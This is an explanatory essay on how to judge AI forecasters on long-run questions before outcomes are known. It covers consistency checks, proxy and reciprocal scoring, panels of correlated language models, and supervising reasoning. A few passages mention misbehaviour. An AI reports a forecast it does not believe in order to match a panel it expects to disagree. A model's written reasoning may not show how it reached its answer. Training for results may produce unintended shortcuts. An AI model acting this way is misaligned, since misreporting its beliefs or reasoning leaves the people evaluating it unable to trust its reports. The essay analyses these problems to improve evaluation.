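When a forecaster fails a consistency check, the judge can calculate the minimum error in its forecasts. Suppose an AI gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1 point and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5 points. The nearest consistent forecasts are 45% for both. Yuan and colleagues use this example to show that adjusting forecasts to make them consistent can make a correct one wrong. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right, and the adjustment raises it to 45%.

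Even so, the total squared error falls, from 0.04 to 0.025. Kotawala shows that this always happens when the true chances are themselves consistent. Let *r* be the original forecasts, *s* the nearest consistent ones and *q* the true chances:

(distance from *r* to *q*)² ≥ (distance from *r* to *s*)² + (distance from *s* to *q*)²

Any average of two consistent sets of forecasts is also consistent, so the consistent sets form a convex region, meaning one without dents. The path from *r* to the nearest point of the region and on to *q* therefore turns by at most a right angle, and the inequality follows from Pythagoras' theorem. The last term can't be negative, so the forecaster's total squared error is at least the squared distance from *r* to the nearest consistent forecasts, which here is 2 × 0.05² = 0.005.

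When a forecaster passes the check, the minimum error it establishes is zero, and the check never sets a maximum. An incoherent forecaster can therefore be more accurate than a coherent one. If the true chances of an event are 10% by 2030 and 12% by 2040, an AI that said 10% and 7% has a total squared error of 0.0025, while a coherent rival that said 50% and 60% has an error of 0.39. A failed check shows that something is wrong with a set of forecasts, but the judge needs other evidence to decide whether another forecaster is better.

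A failed check also shows that forecasts are inconsistent only if the questions are logically related in the way the check assumes. If two questions define the event slightly differently, the AI may be right to give answers that seem to contradict each other. Yuan and colleagues reviewed 50 question sets of each of three types by hand and found no mistakes. By the rule of three, the true error rate for each type could still be almost 6%.

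### Use on long-run questions

Consistency checks suit long-run questions because they give results immediately. Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 checks based on 900 questions that resolve by 2028. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about a stock's return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead. The sure profit from inconsistencies in its forecasts was 0.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar, more than three times the profit for next-day forecasts.

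A judge can even check forecasts that nobody will ever score. An AI that gives human extinction a higher chance by 2050 than by 2100 has made a mistake, even if nobody survives to record the outcome. The conditional check also applies to forecasts about policies that governments never adopt.

For rare events, the judge needs a stricter threshold than 0.01. Suppose an AI gives a catastrophe a 1% chance by 2030 and a 0.1% chance by 2040. The chance by 2040 should be at least as high as the chance by 2030, but it is ten times lower. The forecasts still pass because the arbitrage measure is only 0.005. The rules also allow any chance from 1% to 100% by 2040 if the chance by 2030 is 1%.

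The link between consistency and accuracy is also untested over long periods. Paleka and colleagues measured it on questions that resolved within a few months and only hypothesize that it extends further. Researchers could test this with language models trained only on old text, by checking whether the models with the most consistent forecasts for the following 25 years also have the most accurate ones.

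## Can other forecasters or the reasoning stand in for the outcome?

Two forecasters can each be perfectly consistent and still disagree about a risk by a factor of a hundred. If a judge has to choose between them before the outcome is known, other skilled forecasters' estimates and the reasoning behind each forecast may help.

### Scoring against other forecasters

A proxy score compares a forecast with other forecasters' estimates instead of with the outcome. If a forecaster says *p* and the crowd's estimate is *c*, the simplest version is (*p* − *c*)², which is the Brier score with *c* in place of the outcome. The judge can compute it immediately, even for a question about 2050.

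Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, worked out when this score ranks forecasters correctly in expectation. Suppose the crowd's estimate for an event varies randomly, with average *m* and variance *s*². Then:

expected proxy score = (*p* − *m*)² + *s*²

The best forecast is therefore *m*. A forecaster who knows the true chance *q* should report it only if *m* equals *q*, so the crowd has to be right on average across events with the same true chance. Witkowski and colleagues call such a proxy unbiased. The outcome itself is an unbiased proxy, since it is 1 with probability *q* and 0 otherwise, so the ordinary Brier score is a special case.

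An unbiased crowd would be a better standard than the outcome because it is less noisy. The outcome of a 50% event has a variance of 0.25. If the crowd is typically off by 5 percentage points, its variance is 0.0025, a hundredth as much. As long as the crowd's errors on different questions were independent, a judge would need a hundredth as many questions, so detecting an edge of 0.01 would take about 14 questions instead of about 1,400 resolved ones. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* also recommends comparing forecasters with a crowd because this avoids the luck in outcomes.

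Real crowds are somewhat biased. Witkowski and colleagues tested the idea on 98 questions from the Good Judgment Project, the tournament that identified the first superforecasters. As their proxy, they used the crowd's average forecast, pushed toward 0% or 100% (70% became 84%) to correct for each forecaster having only part of the available information.

They took 210 pairs of forecasters with at least 60 questions in common and tried to tell from 30 questions which forecaster in each pair was better. By their estimate, scoring by actual outcomes identified the better one 82% of the time, and scoring by the proxy 73%. With four questions or fewer, the proxy did slightly better than outcomes. With more, it did worse, presumably because additional questions reduce noise but not the proxy's bias.

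Even so, 73% is impressive for a score that needs no outcomes. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviewed more than 40 ways of identifying skilled forecasters and ranked comparisons with peers just behind measures based on outcomes. But the Good Judgment Project rewarded its forecasters for accuracy, so they had no reason to imitate the crowd. If prizes depended on proxy scores instead, forecasters would have a reason to imitate it.

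### When the crowd is wrong

Suppose the true risk of some event is 2% and the crowd says 10%.

| Forecast | Proxy score (lower is better) | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (correct) | 0.0064 | 0.0196 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.0205 |
| 10% (copies the crowd) | 0 | 0.0260 |
| 18% | 0.0064 | 0.0452 |
| 30% | 0.0400 | 0.0980 |

The forecaster who is right ranks below one who copies the crowd and ties with one who says 18%. Asking more questions doesn't help if the crowd makes the same mistake on every one.

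The proxy score does rank the two worst forecasts correctly. It misranks a pair of forecasts only when their midpoint lies between the true chance and the crowd's estimate. That range includes 6%, the midpoint of 2% and 10%, but not 24%, the midpoint of 18% and 30%. So a proxy score is good at finding forecasters who are much worse than the crowd, but bad at finding those who are better.

Crowds are especially likely to be biased about rare events, because nobody can give a probability below zero to offset estimates that are too high. If the true risk is 0.1%, one person in a hundred who says 10% brings the average up to 0.1%, even if everyone else says 0%. The median avoids this problem, but it can also be wrong.

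Dominus calculated that submitting the market price unchanged on ForecastBench would score 70.93 on the Brier Index, where higher is better, and that 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no better. The benchmark's own baseline models typically scored 68.1 when given the price and only 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%. Most of these systems would therefore improve by moving closer to the price. But Cassi's system scored 5.67 points higher than the unchanged price would, and the superforecasters scored 4.67 points higher. A score based on distance from the price would rank both below a forecaster that simply copied it.

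This doesn't mean that a crowd can never judge an AI better than itself. Call the gap between a forecast and the true chance its error. Averaged over many questions:

proxy score = forecaster's squared error + crowd's squared error − 2 × (forecaster's error × crowd's error)

The crowd's squared error is the same for every AI, so the ranking is correct if the last term is also the same for all of them, for instance because none of their errors are related to the crowd's. Say the crowd is typically off by 8 percentage points, one AI by 5 and another by 10. If all the errors are independent and average zero, the AIs' proxy scores are 0.0089 and 0.0164, so the more accurate AI gets the better score even though it is also more accurate than the crowd.

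If the weaker AI's errors instead have a correlation of 0.8 with the crowd's, its score improves to 0.0036 and it wins easily. It would win with any correlation above about 0.47. An AI trained on human writing may well share people's mistakes, and sharing them improves its proxy score.

### Predicting another group's forecast

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed splitting skilled forecasters into two groups and telling them from the start that each person will be rewarded for predicting the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to work hard and answer honestly, the best way to predict that median is to work out the right answer.

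Forecasters could also all agree on a lazy answer. In the paper's example, three people forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize if they all give the same number. They could all say 0, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. In each case, no one gains by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues show that only the careful answer is stable if everyone knows that at least one person will do the work, the prize is large enough, and careful people would all reach the same answer.

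In a test of the method, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and Covid cases, about four weeks ahead. One group could win prizes for accuracy and another for matching a panel of superforecasters, while a control group could win prizes only by lottery. On a standardized scale where lower is better, the median errors were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the control group. On a broader measure that covered each person's whole range of estimates, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group (*p* = 0.03).

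This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring motivates people to forecast carefully. The experiment doesn't show how well the scores identify the best forecasters, which is what a judge needs to know. It also used short-run questions, where participants could expect superforecasters to be accurate.

For a second study, in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid under each of 13 policies. The teams worked separately but ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to help most, saving more than 40,000 lives that year.

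Nobody can check most of those estimates, because the government didn't adopt the policies. But the forecasters also predicted deaths without any sudden change of policy:

| US Covid deaths | Median forecast | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 280,000 | just under 379,000 |
| 2021 | 110,212 | just under 317,000 by September 29 |

These forecasts were much too low, despite the forecasters' strong records and their incentive to predict one another. Deaths in both years depended on the same pandemic, so this is closer to one miss than two. The teams may still have ranked the policies correctly. Later studies supported their view that banning gatherings of more than 50 people would do little, but found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the best single policy.

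Reciprocal scoring also discourages forecasters from using information that others lack. Karger and colleagues give the example of someone who has read a relevant article in a language few people know. They suggest using large teams, since if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. Large teams don't help if an AI notices something that no human panel would. Suppose the AI believes a risk is 2%, and thinks there is a 30% chance that the panel will find the same evidence and say 2%, but otherwise expects the panel to say 10%. The AI would then score best by reporting 7.6%, the average of the panel answers it expects, rather than the 2% it believes.

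Participants in the 2022 tournament on long-term risks also predicted one another's views. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction, whereas accuracy on the near-term questions was almost unrelated to people's risk estimates. The two measures can therefore favor different forecasters. People may predict others' views well because they understand the risks or because their own views are typical.

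### Answers that are surprisingly common

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, introduced in 2004, is meant to avoid rewarding people just for agreeing with the majority. Each person gives an answer and estimates how many others will give it. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted.

Suppose 100 people forecast whether a court will strike down a law, and 40 of them have read the earlier rulings. Those 40 say yes, but they know most people haven't read the rulings, so they expect only 30% of the group to agree. The other 60 say no and expect just 10% to say yes. On average, the group predicts that 18% will say yes, but 40% do, so "yes" is surprisingly common even though it is the minority answer.

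Atanasov and Himmelstein report that this approach improves accuracy on questions where the obvious answer is wrong. But it needs a group of people who share the relevant knowledge, so it is of little help when a single AI knows something nobody else does. It could also give the wrong answer if the 40 were AI systems that shared a false belief and realized that most people disagreed.

Surrogate scoring, another variant, tries to estimate and correct the crowd's bias. When no outcomes are available, it estimates how often forecasters are wrong from patterns of agreement among their answers to many questions. This also requires their errors to be fairly independent, because the method can't distinguish a mistake that everyone makes from the truth.

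### Panels of AI models

If human panels can't keep up with the best AI forecasters, a judge could use a panel of other AI systems. This would be cheap and fast, but the systems learn from much of the same text.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro concluded that the three amounted to "a single oracle with noise".

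That conclusion is too strong. Spiro's errors are forecasts minus outcomes, so luck in the outcomes makes different forecasters' errors look alike. When an unlikely event happens, everyone who gave it a low probability is wrong in the same direction. For example, if two forecasters make independent errors of 10 percentage points in estimating the probability of events with a 30% chance, the differences between their forecasts and the outcomes have a correlation of about 0.95.

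We can roughly correct for this by treating the Metaculus community's forecasts as the true chances, since they were more accurate than the models' forecasts, with a Brier score of 0.084 compared with 0.161 to 0.183. Luck alone would then produce a correlation of about 0.5, and the correlation between the models' own mistakes would also be about 0.5. Part of the second correlation may come from shared ignorance of recent news, because the models saw only the question and some background.

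By the formula for related questions, ten models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 give about as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and adding more models with that correlation can never raise the figure above two. Averaging also can't remove a bias they all share. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes by 7 to 14 points, far too much to be luck over 568 questions. A panel of these models would have been a biased proxy, much like the crowd that said 10% instead of 2%.

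Tests with known answers avoid the problem of luck. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at cases where two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. In one dataset, they would have chosen the same wrong answer 12.7% of the time by chance, but every pair did so more often. More accurate models agreed more often in these cases, so replacing the models on a panel with more accurate ones may make them less independent.

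*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs of the same thing between GPT-4.1 and Claude models, which often gave the same wrong answers with high confidence. The comparison used only 46 questions, and its result was not statistically significant. The paper warns that agreement between models from different companies is not in itself evidence that they are right. It would be fairer to call it weak evidence, since the models share only some of their errors.

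Human crowds may not stay independent of AI either, because people increasingly consult it. Spiro looked for signs of AI influence in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The community's forecasts moved toward those the models would have produced, but no more than expected if both were moving toward the truth. However, the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated.

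### Testing the forecaster

A judge can also test the abilities that good forecasters tend to have. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot in which 170 people made forecasts and completed number series, pattern puzzles and exercises in updating a probability on new evidence. A larger study had more than 1,000 participants. The researchers used the results to choose the most informative tests for each person, since failing a hard test adds little information about someone who has already failed several easy ones.

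The same project produced *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, which takes an hour and explains 75% of the variation in people's forecasting accuracy, implying a correlation of about 0.87. Sensitivity to base rates and the ability to update on evidence helped predict accuracy even after controlling for general intelligence. The test is a very useful way to screen human forecasters when an organization can't wait months for questions to resolve.

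The test is much less useful for AI forecasters, because its link to accuracy was found in data on people. Someone who is good at number puzzles probably also has other abilities that help with forecasting, but an AI may solve them perfectly and still misjudge a political crisis. If every leading system gets full marks, the test can't separate them. Researchers would have to establish the link again for AI systems using resolved questions, and even then they would know only that the test predicts short-run accuracy.

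### Supervising the process

A judge can examine how the AI arrived at its forecast instead of relying on other forecasters. Ought, a research organization that built AI tools for reasoning, argued in 2022 that developers should supervise the process an AI follows, not only its results. Under this approach, the AI works in understandable steps, and people check them.

Ought listed long-range forecasting among the tasks that need this, because the outcomes come too late to train on. It also worried that an AI trained hard to get good results would get them in ways nobody intended. For instance, a forecaster trained on three-month questions might learn that predicting no change usually scores well.

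To forecast the chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war by 2036, an AI could list past crises, estimate how often they occur and how often one would escalate to nuclear use, and then adjust for current events. If it estimates that there will be two serious crises in ten years, each with a 1% chance of escalating, its forecast is about 2%. A judge can check today whether the list leaves out any crises, the sources support it, and the arithmetic is right.

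As with near-misses, though, the judge can't check the chance of escalation, which matters most. Small errors can also compound, even when no single step looks unreasonable. If a forecast multiplies five estimates and each is 50% too high, the result is 7.6 times what it should be.

### What good reasoning looks like

Judging a forecaster by its reasoning requires knowing which features of reasoning go with accuracy. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe studies of rationales, the short explanations that forecasters post with their forecasts. Researchers have measured the length and reading level of rationales, and used software to detect whether the writer considers base rates, focuses on the past or the future, and weighs conflicting points of view. One of these studies, by Christopher Karvetski and colleagues, found that the best forecasters compared the event with similar past events more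 often and did more to reconcile conflicting arguments.

It makes sense that these habits go with accuracy in people, but an AI can produce the same features on request. Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026), in *Programming Prescience*, interviewed 15 people who had built prizewinning bots for an AI forecasting tournament. The tournament's standard template prompts a bot to act as a professional forecaster, and several builders added advice from research on superforecasters. Once every bot mentions base rates and considers both sides, readers can no longer use these features to tell which bot is better.

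A more elaborate process didn't guarantee better forecasts either. One builder drew on professional forecasting experience to design a bot that made 54 separate predictions for some questions, covering low, middle and high scenarios, but it was among the less competitive bots in the group. The builder of one of the best bots said that "complexity is unintuitively bad". All 15 in the group had won prizes, so the interviews can't show what separates good bots from poor ones, but they suggest that an impressive method is weak evidence of accuracy.

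Most builders evaluated their bots by reading the output, which one called "vibes-based". Reading revealed some clear mistakes. For example, one bot was almost certain a share price would go above some level because it had done so before. Other faults were harder to see. One builder's software sometimes inserted the wrong text into the bot's instructions, and the answer still didn't look obviously broken. The volume of text was also a problem, with one bot producing 10 megabytes of logs for each prediction.

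### Persuasive, accurate or both

Persuasive reasoning can lead to a bad forecast. People can explain almost any outcome convincingly, and language models are very good at doing so. In the tournament on long-term risks, the organizers offered bonuses for persuasive rationales, partly to find out whether persuasiveness is an early sign of accuracy. Few participants changed their minds, and nobody will know for decades whether the most persuasive ones were right about 2100.

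Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest having top forecasters predict how insightful the others will find an explanation. This would give them a reason to evaluate explanations carefully, but it has the same weakness as reciprocal scoring, because an explanation that wrongly convinces the whole group would still score well.

Good forecasts can also come with poor explanations. Dominus quotes a superforecaster's rationale on ForecastBench: "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." It contains hardly any reasoning, but relying on the price is a good strategy. Many experts have reliable hunches they can't explain, and a judge who rewarded only good explanations would give those hunches no credit. A model's written reasoning may also not show how it reached its answer, so the judge could approve a process the model didn't use.

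AI judges don't necessarily do better than human ones. When Alur and colleagues asked a language model to read several forecasts of the same event, weigh their merits and produce its own, its forecasts were substantially less accurate than a simple average of the ones it had read. The model gave too much weight to outliers. It did better when the researchers had it identify where the forecasts disagreed and then search for facts that could resolve the disagreement. So checking specific claims seems to work better than forming an overall impression of the reasoning.

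Reasoning does contain useful information, though. When Yuan and colleagues trained a model to reconcile forecasts, most of the gain in accuracy came from the reasoning. But they trained it on questions that had already resolved, so what it learned about which reasoning is reliable may not apply to forecasts of 2050.

A judge can use other forecasters' answers to decide which reasoning to check. One of the bot builders mainly reads the answers that differ most from the human crowd's, asking, "Is my bot being very smart or very dumb?" If an AI gives 2% and the crowd gives 10%, a proxy score only penalizes the AI for the gap. A judge who reads the reasoning might find that the AI noticed a safety system the crowd overlooked, and can then check whether that system exists. But if the AI and the crowd agree on all the facts and differ only on how likely a crisis is to escalate, the judge has no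 facts left to check.
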